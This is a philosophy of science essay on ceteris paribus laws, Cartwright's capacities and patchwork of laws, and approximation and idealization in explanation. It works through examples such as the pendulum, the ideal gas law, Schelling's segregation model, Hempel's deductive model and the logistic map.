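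Hüttemann and Bird could give the same explanation of why the patient survived, by citing what the venom is disposed to do and what stopped it. But on Hüttemann's account the law itself covers the patient, so a true law can help explain an outcome that looks like an exception to it. Bird's account doesn't apply the law to the patient, so it has to explain the outcome by the disposition instead.

Hüttemann's solution may only move the problem. Peter Lipton objected that a disposition has to be a disposition to do something in certain conditions, and the ceteris paribus clause was supposed to supply those conditions. Venom is disposed to kill when it enters the blood, unless the victim takes an antidote, is immune, or receives some treatment not yet invented, so the list of exceptions is as open-ended as before. This objection is serious for venom and for birds' ability to fly. It is weaker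 for gravitation if a body exerts the same pull whatever else is acting, because then there are no exceptions to list.

### The argument from method

Cartwright's main reason for believing in capacities is the way scientists use experiments. Suppose we want to know how hard a magnet pulls a small steel ball. We measure the pull sideways, across a smooth table, so that the ball's weight does not affect the reading, and get 0.03 newtons at 2 centimetres. Then we put the ball on a kitchen scale and hold the magnet 2 centimetres above it. The ball weighs 0.05 newtons, so it stays on the scale, but the reading should drop from about 5 grams to about 2.

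To predict this, we assumed that the magnet pulls as hard against gravity as it did across the table. The first experiment did not establish that, because nothing else was pulling along the same line. According to Cartwright, removing every other factor reveals a cause's power, but the result applies to mixed cases only if the cause has a fixed capacity that it keeps when other factors are present. Cartwright (2002) adds in *In favour of laws that are not ceteris paribus after all* that scientists who use this procedure commit themselves to such a capacity, because the regularity they found in ideal conditions does not justify the procedure.

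This shows what scientists assume when they carry a result over, but the assumption is sometimes false. Cartwright herself gives an example from optical fibres in *Fundamentalism vs the Patchwork of Laws* (1994). A pulse of light normally spreads out as it travels down a fibre. Intense light also changes how the glass refracts, which narrows the pulse, and with the right fibre and the right laser the two effects cancel. When researchers first tried this in 1980, the fibres and lasers they could easily get happened to match. Anyone who had seen only those might have wrongly concluded that all such fibres keep pulses in shape.

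Julian Reiss therefore asked how we can know that we have measured a capacity, rather than a strength the cause has only in the setting where we measured it. Cartwright admitted that her 1989 book says little about this. She agreed with him that the evidence has to be inductive and draw on many different cases. So the magnet experiment is not enough by itself. If the scale does show 2 grams, that is some evidence that the magnet's pull is stable. If salt saves 2 minutes of cooking at sea level and 5 on a mountain, that is evidence against salt having a stable capacity to save 2 minutes.

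Even if the results do carry over, a sceptic can attribute this entirely to a regular way in which causes combine, which is what Schmidt-Petri thinks Mill meant. Cartwright replies that the regularities this requires do not exist. A true regularity linking a body's circumstances to the total gravitational force on it would need a term for every piece of matter in the universe, and any given arrangement of all that matter is unlikely to occur even twice. We can state the law briefly only by saying what each piece would contribute on its own, a situation that never occurs.

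That reply works well against someone who wants laws to be regularities in what we observe, but less well against someone who believes that component forces exist. A strict law giving the magnet's pull on the ball, whatever else is pulling on it, would explain equally well why the scale shows 2 grams.

Cartwright also has to be careful about inferring capacities from the success of the method. In her 1994 paper she refuses to infer universal laws from the success of physics in the laboratory, because she sees no need to explain that success: "Theories are successful where they are successful, and that's that." One could say the same of experiments like the one with the magnet. She would probably answer that we needed the capacity to make the prediction, so it is not an extra hypothesis to explain why the prediction came true. She can give this answer only if a capacity claim is the fairly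 modest claim that a cause contributes the same thing over some range of mixtures.

### Objections to capacities

In *Cartwright's Realist Toil*, Psillos (2003) worries that capacities are too easy to attribute. If a thing can have a capacity that never shows, we could say that unsupported bodies have a capacity to rise and that something always masks it. We could even say that they have both a capacity to rise and a capacity to fall. He asks what would distinguish a capacity that never shows from one that doesn't exist.

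The magnet suggests part of an answer. It doesn't lift the ball, but it changes the reading on the scale, so we can detect its contribution even when the ball stays put. No similar reading supports a capacity to rise. But some masked capacities have no detectable effect. If an aspirin does nothing for a headache, our only reason to think that this tablet could have relieved one is that other aspirins have.

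Cartwright holds that one good case can reveal a capacity. Psillos replies that a single headache that goes away after someone takes aspirin might have gone away by chance. Cartwright can point out that a well-designed experiment rules out the other explanations, but Psillos thinks we know which factors to control only because we know which ones regularly make a difference. He seems to be right about aspirin, and his view fits Cartwright's own admission that the evidence for a capacity has to come from many cases.

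Psillos also objects that capacities add nothing to the causal laws we already had. We notice that headaches usually go away after aspirin, and then say that aspirin has the capacity to relieve them. He describes taking an aspirin while his baby daughter screams with colic, and his headache persists. He could say that the screaming has a capacity to neutralize aspirin, but then he would also have to say that milder screaming has a capacity to let aspirin work, and so on for every variation, with each new capacity just restating what happened.

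A defender of capacities can reply that a capacity claim has consequences that the regularity lacks. The regularity "Across a table, the magnet pulls the ball with 0.03 newtons" implies nothing about the kitchen scale. The claim that the magnet keeps this power there implies that the scale will read 2 grams, and it would be wrong if the scale showed 4. The capacities Psillos imagines for the screaming have no such consequences, which is a good reason not to believe in them.

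Hydrogen is a harder case. Hoefer, in *For Fundamentalism*, points out that a proton and an electron have the capacity to attract each other, so we would expect them to collide. Instead they form a stable atom. Adding a capacity to form stable atoms explains nothing. The Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, gives both the stable states and the colours of light that hydrogen emits. Cartwright insists that we should read even this equation as a statement about capacities. Perhaps we can, but nobody would have found the energies of hydrogen by starting from capacities.

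The remaining objection is that a capacity explains an actual outcome only if we know how it combines with others. We cannot work out what the scale will show from the magnet's and the Earth's powers to pull until we subtract one force from the other. Defenders accept this and say that the capacities explain the outcome together with a rule of combination. But such rules are not always available, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a further difficulty for anyone who, like Bird, bases every law on dispositions. If the rule of combination also rests on a disposition, we seem to need another rule for how that disposition contributes, and then another. It would be simpler to accept that at least one law, the rule of combination, does not describe a capacity.

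### A banknote in the wind

In 1933 the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath remarked that a physicist cannot say where in St Stephen's Square a thousand-dollar bill will land after the wind sweeps it away. Cartwright used his example in 1994 to introduce a new position, which she developed in *The Dappled World* (1999). She had earlier argued that the laws of physics are false, but now said that they may be literally true in some places only. She argued against fundamentalism, the belief that they hold everywhere, and suggested that nature may be governed by a patchwork of laws, with different systems in different domains.

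On this view, capacities apply more widely than laws. A law describes the regular behaviour of what Cartwright calls a nomological machine, a stable arrangement of parts with stable capacities, shielded well enough from outside influences. People build most of these machines, such as lasers and pendulum clocks, but the solar system is a natural one. According to *Where do laws of nature come from?*, a chapter of the 1999 book, laws hold only while such a machine is running properly, though its parts keep their capacities when it stops.

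Most physicists take Newton's second law, F = ma, to hold for every body in every situation. Cartwright adds the condition "if nothing interferes". A natural objection is that only another force could interfere, and the law already covers the total force. She replies that some causes of motion may not be forces. Mechanics partially models the banknote as an unsupported object near the Earth, which gives the force of gravity, but it has no model of this wind acting on this piece of paper.

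Cartwright does not deny that gravity affects the banknote. In her view, a force by its nature "tries" to produce an acceleration, and does so by contributing a component to the total acceleration, even if other causes contribute too. This is surprising because she had argued in 1983 that a body moving north-east has no northward motion as a part.

Suppose the note has a mass of 1 gram and at some moment is accelerating upwards at 2 metres per second per second. By Newton's second law, the total force on it is 0.002 newtons upwards. Gravity pulls it down with about 0.0098 newtons, so the wind must be pushing it up with about 0.0118 newtons. On Hoefer's description, a fundamentalist would believe that a force of that size really acted on the note, and that other laws of physics would in principle yield the same figure. Cartwright thinks we have no good reason to believe either claim. The subtraction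 doesn't give us a reason, because it would produce some figure for the wind however the note moved.

Neither Hoefer nor Cartwright thinks that anyone can predict where the note will land, or that its fluttering refutes Newton's second law. Hoefer thinks the law holds but the forces are too complicated to work out, while Cartwright thinks a theory does not apply to a situation it cannot describe, so the situation cannot count against the theory.

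Hoefer, who defends universal laws, argues that Cartwright asks too much of her opponents when she expects them to derive the behaviour of banknotes, or of burning petrol in an engine, from basic physics. A fundamentalist can believe that the laws hold inside the engine without believing that anyone could do this. Hoefer also argues from simplicity that if a mathematical law governs a hydrogen atom in a spectrometer, we should expect it to govern one in a living room. The same few kinds of particle make up everything, inside laboratories and outside, and the two atoms are presumably much alike.

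Cartwright answers that this hypothesis is less simple than it looks, because atoms in different places are subject to different influences. The law will hold in the living room if the theory's concepts can describe everything there that affects the atom. She sees no reason to assume that physics can describe every influence just because it can describe some, though she does not require anyone to have shown case by case that it can, and she does not restrict the law to laboratories.

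Hoefer seems to have the better case about the banknote. Cartwright accepts that fluid dynamics could provide a workable model if we knew whether the note was flat, folded or crumpled, but she regards it as a separate discipline, only loosely connected with mechanics. Yet the central equations of fluid dynamics come from applying Newton's second law to small volumes of fluid, with added assumptions about pressure and viscosity, and engineers can use a balance to measure the push of moving air on an object. What we lack is mostly information about the note and the air, and there is little sign of a cause that isn't a force. This does not show that the same is true of every motion.

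Hoefer, however, puts his faith in whatever laws eventually replace our present ones. He thinks quantum mechanics and general relativity are both false, though close to the truth in their own areas. He concedes that Cartwright's view would be the more accurate if physics had to stop with its present theories. If he is right, Newton's second law is at best an approximation to a true law that covers the banknote, and a defender of present explanations still has to say how an approximation can explain.

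## Approximation and idealization

A law that is only approximately right about a banknote might describe the real banknote slightly wrongly, or it might be exactly right about an imaginary object that resembles the banknote. Norton (2012) distinguishes the two in *Approximation and Idealization*. An approximation is an inexact description of the real system. An idealization is a different system, real or fictional, some of whose properties inexactly describe the real one.

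### One equation, two uses

Norton's example is a body of unit mass falling through a medium that slightly resists it. Its speed v changes according to

dv/dt = g − kv,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and k measures the friction. If the body starts from rest, its speed after time t is

v = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + gk²t³/6 − …

If k is small and the fall has just begun, the first term is nearly equal to the body's speed. Saying that this body falls at speed gt is therefore an approximation. We can turn it into an idealization by imagining a second body that falls in a vacuum. The equation v = gt is exactly true of the second body and roughly true of the first.

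We can always turn an idealization into an approximation by dropping the imaginary system and keeping the description, but the reverse isn't always possible. For example, biologists describe the growth of a bacterial colony that keeps doubling by n(t) = n(0)e^(kt), which is inexact because it usually gives a fraction of a bacterium. The relative error shrinks as the colony grows, but an infinite colony can't serve as the idealized system, because both sides of the equation would be infinite and it would no longer describe how the colony grows.

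Sometimes no limiting system exists. The ratio of a sphere's surface area to its volume is 3/r, where r is the radius, so it approaches zero as the sphere grows. But no sphere has a ratio of zero, because its points would have to be infinitely far from its centre, and any two points in space are a finite distance apart. Zero still approximates the ratio for very large spheres.

In other cases the limiting system exists but has the wrong properties. If we keep stretching a sphere of radius 1 in one direction, we get ellipsoids whose ratio of surface area to volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. The limit of this stretching is an infinite cylinder, whose ratio is 2. Using the cylinder to represent a very long ellipsoid would therefore give a ratio about 15 per cent too low.

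Physicists face this problem when they treat a gas or a crystal as having infinitely many particles. Norton shows that an infinite chain of masses joined by springs can start moving spontaneously, which violates the conservation of energy. No finite chain does this. He concludes that physicists can use the mathematical limit to approximate the properties of real matter even when an infinite piece of matter would behave differently.

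### A pendulum released at 20 degrees

Textbooks give the period of a pendulum, the time it takes to swing across and back, as

T = 2π√(L/g),

where L is its length. For a length of 1 metre, with g at 9.81 metres per second per second, this comes to 2.006 seconds.

The formula comes from a simplification. According to Newton's mechanics, the angle θ between the string and the vertical changes as

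d²θ/dt² = −(g/L) sin θ.

This is hard to solve, so textbooks replace sin θ with θ, measured in radians. At 20 degrees, θ is 0.3491 and sin θ is 0.3420, so the replacement makes the pull towards the middle about 2 per cent too strong at the ends of the swing, and by less elsewhere. Without the replacement, a pendulum released at an angle θ₀ has the period

T = 2π√(L/g) · (1 + θ₀²/16 + 11θ₀⁴/3072 + …).

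For 20 degrees, the second term in the brackets is 0.0076 and the third is 0.00005. The corrected period is therefore 2.021 seconds, about 0.8 per cent longer than the simple formula gives.

The equation T = 2π√(L/g) is false of this pendulum, but it is true that its period is within 1 per cent of 2π√(L/g), as long as air resistance and the weight of the string don't add more than about another 0.2 per cent. Apart from such influences, the same is true of every pendulum released at less than about 23 degrees. The 1 per cent tolerance allows for an error that is present in every swing, whereas the exceptions to minutis rectis laws depend on rare arrangements of the details.

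We can therefore replace the false equation with a true generalization with a stated range and tolerance, which satisfies Hempel and Oppenheim's requirement that an explanation contain only truths. The generalization implies that a 1-metre pendulum has a period of about 2 seconds and a 4-metre one about 4, but it does not explain why wide swings take slightly longer than narrow ones.

The equation also applies exactly to a pendulum that Christiaan Huygens designed in the seventeenth century. Its string wraps against curved plates as it swings, so the bob follows a curve called a cycloid instead of an arc of a circle. Apart from friction and similar disturbances, the pendulum's period is 2π√(L/g) however wide the swing. In Norton's terms, Huygens's pendulum is an idealization of the ordinary one, and a clockmaker can very nearly build it.

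### Approximations that theory does not dictate

The theory that supplies the exact equation for the pendulum also shows how much accuracy we lose by simplifying it. In "For Phenomenological Laws", another essay in her 1983 book, Cartwright argued that the pendulum is not typical, because approximations often bring physicists closer to the facts than the theory alone does. If it were typical, the theory would be true and each approximation would make our description slightly less true. She also argued that neither the theory nor the facts determine which approximation to make.

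One of her examples is an excited atom that loses energy by giving off light. Atoms of this kind decay exponentially. If half of them decay in the first ten nanoseconds, half of the rest decay in the next ten, and so on. To derive this, physicists start from an equation for a quantity c, whose squared size is the probability that the atom is still excited. In simplified notation,

dc/dt = −∫ G(ω) [ ∫₀ᵗ e^(i(ω₀ − ω)(t − s)) c(s) ds ] dω.

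Here ω is the frequency of the light, G(ω) measures how strongly the atom interacts with light of that frequency, and ω₀ is the frequency corresponding to the energy the atom loses. The inner integral runs over all earlier times s, so the rate of decay depends on the atom's whole past and the exact solution is not quite exponential.

Physicists can simplify the equation by dealing with the frequencies first. Only frequencies near ω₀ seem to matter much, so they treat G as a constant. The dependence on the past then disappears, and the solution is c = e^(−γt/2), where γ is the rate of decay. Alternatively, they can deal with the times first. Since c changes slowly while the other factor oscillates quickly, they take c outside the inner integral and let that integral run to infinity. This gives

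c = e^(−(γ/2 + iΔ)t).

The atom decays at the same rate as before, but the new term Δ slightly shifts its energy and therefore the frequency of the light it emits.

The shift is a real effect, which Willis Lamb and Robert Retherford discovered in hydrogen in 1947. It is only a few millionths of an electronvolt, whereas about 10 electronvolts separate hydrogen's two lowest levels. Both simplifications have a sensible physical justification, but Cartwright argued that a physicist could not tell from those justifications that one of the simplifications removes a real effect.

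A defender of the theory can say that the theory does distinguish between them. The shift depends on how G varies far from ω₀, and the first method assumes that G is constant, so a physicist who checked what that assumption left out would find the missing term. This is a good reply, but it overstates how much the theory helped. Taken at face value, the formula for Δ gives an infinite result, and physicists had to develop further methods to get a finite one.

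Cartwright uses the same atoms to argue that approximations can improve on a theory. The exact equation implies that decay departs slightly from the exponential law at very short and very long times. When she wrote, experiments had not found these departures. Rolf Winter had followed manganese-56 for 34 half-lives, after which only about one atom in 17 billion is left, and its decay still fitted the exponential law. So the approximation seemed to have led physicists from a slightly wrong prediction to a correct law.

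Later experiments count against this. In 1997, Mark Raizen's group at the University of Texas found that sodium atoms escaping from a trap made of laser light depart from the exponential law at very short times. In 2006, Rothe, Hintschich and Monkman reported departures at long times in the glow of organic molecules. In these systems, the exponential approximation was less accurate than the theory. Cartwright's other claim has held up better. Physicists have to choose between approximations, and they sometimes learn which was right only from an experiment.

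### Laws that are true only in models

Approximation is central to Cartwright's simulacrum account of explanation. A simulacrum has the appearance of a thing without its substance. On her account, physicists explain a phenomenon by building a model of it that fits the theory and deriving from the model laws close to the phenomenological laws that hold of the real thing. She holds that the fundamental laws are true only of the objects in the model.

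A physicist may explain a laser by modelling its atoms as having only two or three energy levels, although real atoms have many more. Some properties of the model belong to the real laser. Cartwright called the others "properties of convenience", because physicists include them to make the mathematics manageable. Different models of the same laser can suit different purposes, so one model's success is not evidence that its equations are literally true of the laser.

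The account fits the textbook pendulum well, since T = 2π√(L/g) is exactly true of a pendulum whose restoring force is proportional to its angle. It fits Norton's growing spheres less well. If an infinite sphere is impossible, no object in a model has a surface-to-volume ratio of zero, yet zero is still a usable approximation. So at least some approximations must work by describing real things inexactly.

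A bigger difficulty is that the account does not by itself determine which models explain. A model of the solar system that includes the planet Vulcan fits Newton's theory and can yield the missing 43 arcseconds of Mercury's advance. Cartwright could reject it because she requires the causes in an explanation to exist, and Vulcan does not exist. But then a model explains Mercury's orbit partly because something in it is true of the solar system, and we need to know how much of the model has to be true.

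### When an idealization is harmless

Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober offered an answer in *Cartwright on Explanation and Idealization* (2002). Collin Rice quotes their definition in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*. A causal model contains an idealization if it correctly describes some of the causes at work but falsely assumes that others are absent. The idealization is harmless if correcting it would not change the predicted value much, and a model whose idealizations are harmless can explain. A model that includes Vulcan does not qualify, because it adds a cause that does not exist.

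They applied this to optimality models in evolutionary biology, which predict a trait by calculating which version natural selection would favour. Geoffrey Parker's work on dung flies is a well-known case. The longer a male mates with a female, the more of her eggs he fertilizes, but the gain per minute falls, and he could be looking for another female. Parker calculated that the best time to stop was after about 41 minutes, but males stopped after about 36.

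If a fuller model gave 36 minutes instead of 41, the prediction would change by about 12 per cent. Whether that is "much" depends on what we want to explain. The change seems small enough if we want to know why mating lasts neither ten minutes nor two hours, but too large if we want to know why it lasts 36 minutes rather than 41.

Some biologists regard such models as temporary. According to Potochnik (2007), in *Optimality Modeling and Explanatory Generality*, Richard Lewontin saw them as a shortcut that models with genetic information would replace. She argues that they have a permanent place because, in certain contexts, they best explain some central kinds of evolutionary outcome. Rice (2013), in *Moving Beyond Causes*, argues that many optimality models explain why a population reaches an equilibrium without accurately representing the causes that take it there. If he is right, Elgin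 and Sober's requirement that a model describe some of the causes correctly is too strict.

The definition gives sensible results in some cases with large errors. For the tube of sugar water with one end kept warmer, adding the effect of temperature to Fick's law changes the prediction from a flow to no flow. Omitting that effect is therefore not harmless, and Fick's law alone does not explain why the sugar stays where it is. The law of gravitation alone does not explain how an electron and a proton move, either. So Elgin and Sober answer Cartwright about approximations, but not about combined causes whose effects are roughly equal in size.

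Other large errors do less damage. If we attach the pendulum's bob to a light rod and release it at 150 degrees, almost upside down, the period is 76 per cent longer than the simple formula gives. But the exact period is always 2π√(L/g) multiplied by a factor that depends only on the angle of release. If we release two pendulums at the same angle and one is four times as long as the other, its period is exactly twice as long, as the simple formula implies. The idealization is therefore harmless when we want to explain how the period depends on length, though not when we want to explain the period itself.

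Economists face a version of this problem when they assume that people maximize perfectly. *Idealisations in Economics*, a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, points out that the error in this assumption may not matter to one prediction but still matter to another, such as a prediction about discrimination in the job market. If the only support for an idealized model is that its predictions come true, economists have to test each new prediction separately.

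It may also be hard to know that an idealization is harmless before anyone has corrected it. One influential defence of idealizations, which *Deidealization* traces to Ernan McMullin and Leszek Nowak, is that scientists will correct them as science advances. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, think the usual philosophical picture of such corrections is itself too idealized, and that physicists can justify a model without undoing every false assumption in it. For example, we can calculate the first correction to the pendulum's period, and see that it is under 1 per cent, without solving the full equation or adding the air and the string to the model.

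### Whether the false parts do any work

Even a harmless idealization is false, and philosophers disagree about what the falsehood contributes. Michael Strevens's answer is that it marks what makes no difference. One of the standard examples is the ideal gas law,

PV = NkT,

where P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, N the number of molecules, T the temperature and k a constant. Physicists can derive the law by assuming that the molecules do not interact. Real molecules do interact, but in a thin, hot gas this hardly affects the relation between pressure, volume and temperature. On Strevens's view, setting the interactions to zero is a vivid way of saying that they are irrelevant, which is true.

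In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, Catherine Elgin (2022) argues that scientists not only may leave out such details but should, because too much information hides the patterns they need to see. In her view, the patterns are real, but many show up only under idealizing assumptions. Angela Potochnik defends a similar view in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017). She argues that scientists seek to understand causal patterns, and that idealizations help by representing a complicated system as if it simply followed one of those patterns. She does not think scientists need to remove the idealizations later.

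Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, reply that only the approximately true parts of an idealized model contribute knowledge, while the false parts are conveniences. For gases, they compare the ideal law with a more accurate one, the virial equation:

PV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + D/V³ + …

B accounts for interactions between pairs of molecules, C for interactions among triples, and so on. When the gas is thin, V is large and these terms almost vanish, which leaves the ideal gas law. A physicist could therefore discover that the interactions are irrelevant without assuming that they don't exist. That false assumption makes the calculation easier and draws attention to the result, but it is trustworthy only because the longer calculation agrees with it. If the extra terms had stayed large, the assumption would have wrongly implied that the interactions were irrelevant.

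The interaction terms stay large in some conditions. For carbon dioxide at room temperature, they change the result by about half a per cent at ordinary pressure and by about 5 per cent at ten times that pressure. So the interactions are irrelevant only for some gases, within a limited range of temperature and pressure, and to someone who can tolerate a certain error.

Sullivan and Khalifa make the same argument about Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling placed two types of agent on a grid and had each one move if fewer than 30 per cent of its neighbours were of its own type. The grid became segregated, although no agent needed all its neighbours to be of its own type. The model leaves out the cost of moving, racial prejudice and laws that kept people apart. Later researchers used survey data on people's actual preferences and still found that they can contribute to segregation.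 If the researchers had found that all segregation came from prejudice and racist institutions, Schelling's grid would have given us no reason to think otherwise. This seems right, because a simulation can show that preferences could produce segregation without showing that they have done so in a real city.

An obvious objection is that people might never have found these truths without the idealizations. Sullivan and Khalifa answer with a deliberately silly case, in which people can grasp that Einstein's IQ is irrelevant to the behaviour of gases only by pretending that gas particles are a community of thinking beings who have banished Einstein. The pretence leads them to a truth, but nobody would say it has any value as knowledge.

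They claim only that the known examples don't require us to say that falsehoods contribute to understanding, and do not claim to have proved that falsehoods never do. Their comparison also depends on finding a more accurate model that doesn't need the falsehood, and such models often contain falsehoods of their own. Physicists usually derive the virial equation by letting the number of molecules and the size of the container go to infinity. If Norton is right, this can be just a way to calculate an approximate value for a large but finite gas, rather than a description of an infinite one.

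*Models Don't Decompose That Way*, by Rice, objects more generally that our best models typically do not divide into accurate parts that contribute to their success and inaccurate parts that do not. The pendulum example partly supports this argument. Replacing sin θ with θ changes the pull on the bob at every angle except zero, so we cannot remove a false part of the equation and leave a true one. But we can derive a true statement from the false equation, namely that the period of a pendulum released at a small angle is within 1 per cent of 2π√(L/g). Sullivan and Khalifa can keep most of their position if they say that an idealized model is valuable for its approximately true consequences, whether or not these correspond to separate parts of the model.

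Catherine Elgin and Potochnik disagree with Sullivan and Khalifa about explanation less than they first seem to. Elgin and Potochnik are mainly concerned with what people need to understand something. A student may need the simple equation to see why longer pendulums swing more slowly, because the exact one is too complicated to take in. Sullivan and Khalifa accept that a model has to be intelligible to the people who use it, but they count this as convenience. Either way, needing a falsehood to grasp an explanation does not show that the falsehood makes the explanation correct.

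### What "approximately true" means for a law

Sullivan and Khalifa's position depends on the idea of approximate truth, since they do not count approximately true statements among the falsehoods they criticize. In *Confirming Idealized Theories and Scientific Realism*, Liu complains that philosophers often add the phrase "approximately true" to their claims without changing anything else.

We can define "approximately true" for a single law by specifying a quantity, a tolerance and a range of cases. The law is approximately true of that quantity if, in every case in the range, the value it gives differs from the actual value by no more than the tolerance. For example, the pendulum formula gives the period to within 1 per cent for release angles of up to 20 degrees. This claim has no exceptions, so we have turned an approximate law into a strict one.

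How much error we can tolerate in an approximation depends on our purposes. Norton thinks there is probably no single standard, because an error of 10 per cent can be very good in one context and hopeless in another.

The choice of quantity matters just as much. The formula's error in the period of our 1-metre pendulum is always 0.8 per cent, but its error in the position of the bob builds up. After about 2 minutes and 12 seconds, the formula is half a cycle ahead and puts the bob on the wrong side. A clock built from this pendulum using the formula would lose about 11 minutes a day. Norton's example is a clay brick, which can stand in for a wooden block when we study how blocks stack, but not when we study how they float.

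A good approximation can become a bad one when it is applied over a wider range. If the friction coefficient of Norton's falling body is 0.1 per second, the formula v = gt is 0.5 per cent too high after a tenth of a second and 58 per cent too high after ten seconds. Nicholaos Jones argues that idealizing conditions help to determine the content of a hypothesis, so a hypothesis is not false just because it contains them. On this view, which resembles Lange's view of Boyle's law, the ideal gas law does not cover gases at high pressure. But limiting the range is not enough without a tolerance for error. The simple pendulum formula is never exactly right for a pendulum that swings in an arc, even a very small one, so limiting the range could not remove all the error without excluding every swing.

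In *Explanation by Idealized Theories* (2018), Ilkka Niiniluoto proposes that the laws in an explanation need only be truthlike, meaning close enough to the truth, whereas Hempel required them to be true. Cartwright also denies that a law must be true to explain, but Niiniluoto still requires it to be close to the truth.

It is hard to say when a whole theory, which deals with many quantities, is close to the truth. David Miller showed in the 1970s that the answer can depend on the words we use. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. Ann says it is cold, rainy and windy, and Bob says it is cold, dry and still. Ann has made one mistake and Bob has made three, so Ann seems closer to the truth. Now call weather "Minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. The actual weather is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. In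 these terms, Ann's description is cold, not Minnesotan and not Arizonan, so she has made three mistakes. Bob's is cold, Minnesotan and Arizonan, so he has made only one.

Most people will reply that "rainy" describes weather better than "Minnesotan", which is reasonable because rain has its own causes and we can measure it with a rain gauge. This reply relies on a judgement about which quantities matter, and physicists have to make such judgements too. For example, Newton's theory gives the angle that Mercury travels between one perihelion and the next to better than one part in ten million, but it gives the advance of the perihelion only to within 8 per cent and misses the Sun's own share of that advance entirely.

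## Whether an explanation must predict the exact outcome

Whether Newton's theory comes close enough to explain the advance of Mercury's perihelion depends partly on whether an explanation must yield the exact outcome. Hempel and Oppenheim held that anyone who had an adequate explanation beforehand could have used it to predict the event. Hempel defended this claim against a series of counterexamples in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science*. His main reason is that an answer to "Why did it happen?" must show that the event "was to be expected", either with certainty or with reasonable probability. Information that shows this would also have supported a prediction if it had been available before the event.

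Hempel was less sure of the converse claim, that any argument good enough to predict an event would also explain it. Koplik spots, small whitish spots inside the cheeks, appear early in measles. A doctor who sees them can predict a fever, but the spots do not seem to explain it.

### The cause of a rare effect

Michael Scriven's best-known counterexample is paresis, a form of dementia and paralysis that only people with syphilis develop. Most people with syphilis never develop it, so if all we know about a man is that he has syphilis, we should predict that he will not get paresis. But if he does get it, Scriven argued, his syphilis explains it, because nothing else causes paresis.

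Hempel answered that a necessary condition for an event does not usually explain it. Only someone with a ticket can win the Irish Sweepstakes, but buying a ticket does not explain why a man won first prize. Hempel thought that when we do accept such an explanation, we are assuming something more. His example is skin cancer after intense ultraviolet radiation. Suppose some people are sensitive to radiation and always get cancer after enough exposure. The exposure and the sensitivity together entail the cancer, so anyone who knew about both could have predicted it. But doctors may have no test for the sensitivity and discover it only when the cancer appears.

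Hempel called such explanations self-evidencing because the event they explain is part of our evidence for one of the premises. They are not circular, since the premises do not include the statement that the event occurred. For example, astronomers explain the dark lines in a star's spectrum by the hydrogen, helium and calcium in its atmosphere, and those lines may be their only evidence that the elements are there.

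This answer works if there really is a hidden sensitivity, but not if syphilis leads to paresis purely by chance, say in 7 per cent of cases, because then no further fact about the patient made his illness likely. Hempel accepted statistical explanations only when they make the event probable. Wesley Salmon dropped this requirement. He held that an explanation should give the correct probability, and that a high probability does not make the explanation better.

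The lottery comparison is also weaker than it looks. Having a ticket does explain why a man won when his brother, who had no ticket, did not. It doesn't explain why he won when another ticket holder did not, which is what people usually wonder about a lottery. Likewise, syphilis explains why a man has paresis when his uninfected brother does not, but not why he has it when most other people with syphilis do not. Bas van Fraassen and others later built theories of explanation around such contrasts.

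### A rule that is exact but hard to use

In Scriven's example we know only some of the causes. But we can know the whole mechanism and still be unable to predict the outcome. Take a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replace it according to the rule

x → 4x(1 − x).

The rule that replaces x with 4x(1 − x) at each step is a case of the logistic map, a step-by-step version of the logistic equation for population growth. The rule involves no chance, and nothing interferes with it. If x is exactly 0.75, it stays there, because 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75. Now suppose we measure the starting value as 0.75 but it is really 0.7500000001, an error of 10⁻¹⁰.

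| Step | Predicted value | Actual value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.7500000001 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.7500001 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.7501 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 0.849 |
| 33 | 0.75 | 0.003 |

The error roughly doubles at each step. If we write x as sin²φ, then 4x(1 − x) is 4 sin²φ cos²φ, which equals sin²(2φ). Each step therefore doubles the angle φ, along with any error in it. Since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion, after 33 steps an error of 10⁻¹⁰ grows to nearly 1, the whole range of x. Measuring the starting value to ten more decimal places would give us only about 33 more steps of useful predictions.

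This does not strictly refute Hempel, who claimed only that an explanation would have supported a prediction if we had known all its premises in time. The rule and the exact starting value together do entail every later value. But nobody can measure a real quantity to unlimited precision, so it means little to say that such an explanation "could have" served as a prediction. Someone who knows the rule and only ten decimal places of the starting value still understands a good deal about the system. For example, they can work out that from almost any starting value, x will be below 0.1 about 20 per cent of the time and above 0.9 equally often.

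An explanation can fail to predict the outcome without entailing anything false. If we say only that the starting value is within 10⁻¹⁰ of 0.75, the rule allows any value from 0.003 to 1 at step 33. This prediction is true but almost useless. Kepler's ellipse law, by contrast, falsely entails that Mercury's perihelion doesn't move. Similarly, patients with syphilis who never develop paresis are counterexamples to "syphilis always causes paresis" but not to "syphilis sometimes causes paresis."

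Cartwright's argument that explanatory laws are not true depends on cases in which the laws describe the facts incorrectly. An explanation that does not specify the exact outcome is incomplete, but everything in it may be true.

### What the question asks for

Whether an explanation is incomplete depends on what we want to explain. Hempel discusses a copper rod that someone heats and stretches at the same time. He thinks either the law about heating or the law about stretching is enough alone to explain why the rod got longer. But to explain why it got longer by a certain amount, we need both causes and a quantitative law for their joint effect.

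Suppose that heating alone would lengthen the rod by 0.8 millimetres and stretching alone by 0.5, and that together they lengthen it by 1.3. To explain why the increase was exactly 1.3 millimetres, we have to give the size of both causes and the rule for combining them. We can explain why it was 1.3 rather than 0.8 by mentioning only the stretching, because the heating would have been the same in either case. Measurements of this rod don't help explain why copper rods in general get longer when heated. They get longer because atoms vibrate more widely in hot copper, and the forces between them resist being pushed together more strongly than being pulled apart, so the average distance between them grows.

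In another of Scriven's examples, someone reaches for a dictionary, knocks the table with a knee and spills ink on the carpet. Scriven thought that we could be as certain of this explanation as a cave-dweller would be, without knowing any relevant laws of physics. Hempel replied that the knock explains only why the carpet got stained, and that laws covering this are probably available. Nobody knows laws that would give the size and shape of the stain, but the explanation doesn't cover those details.

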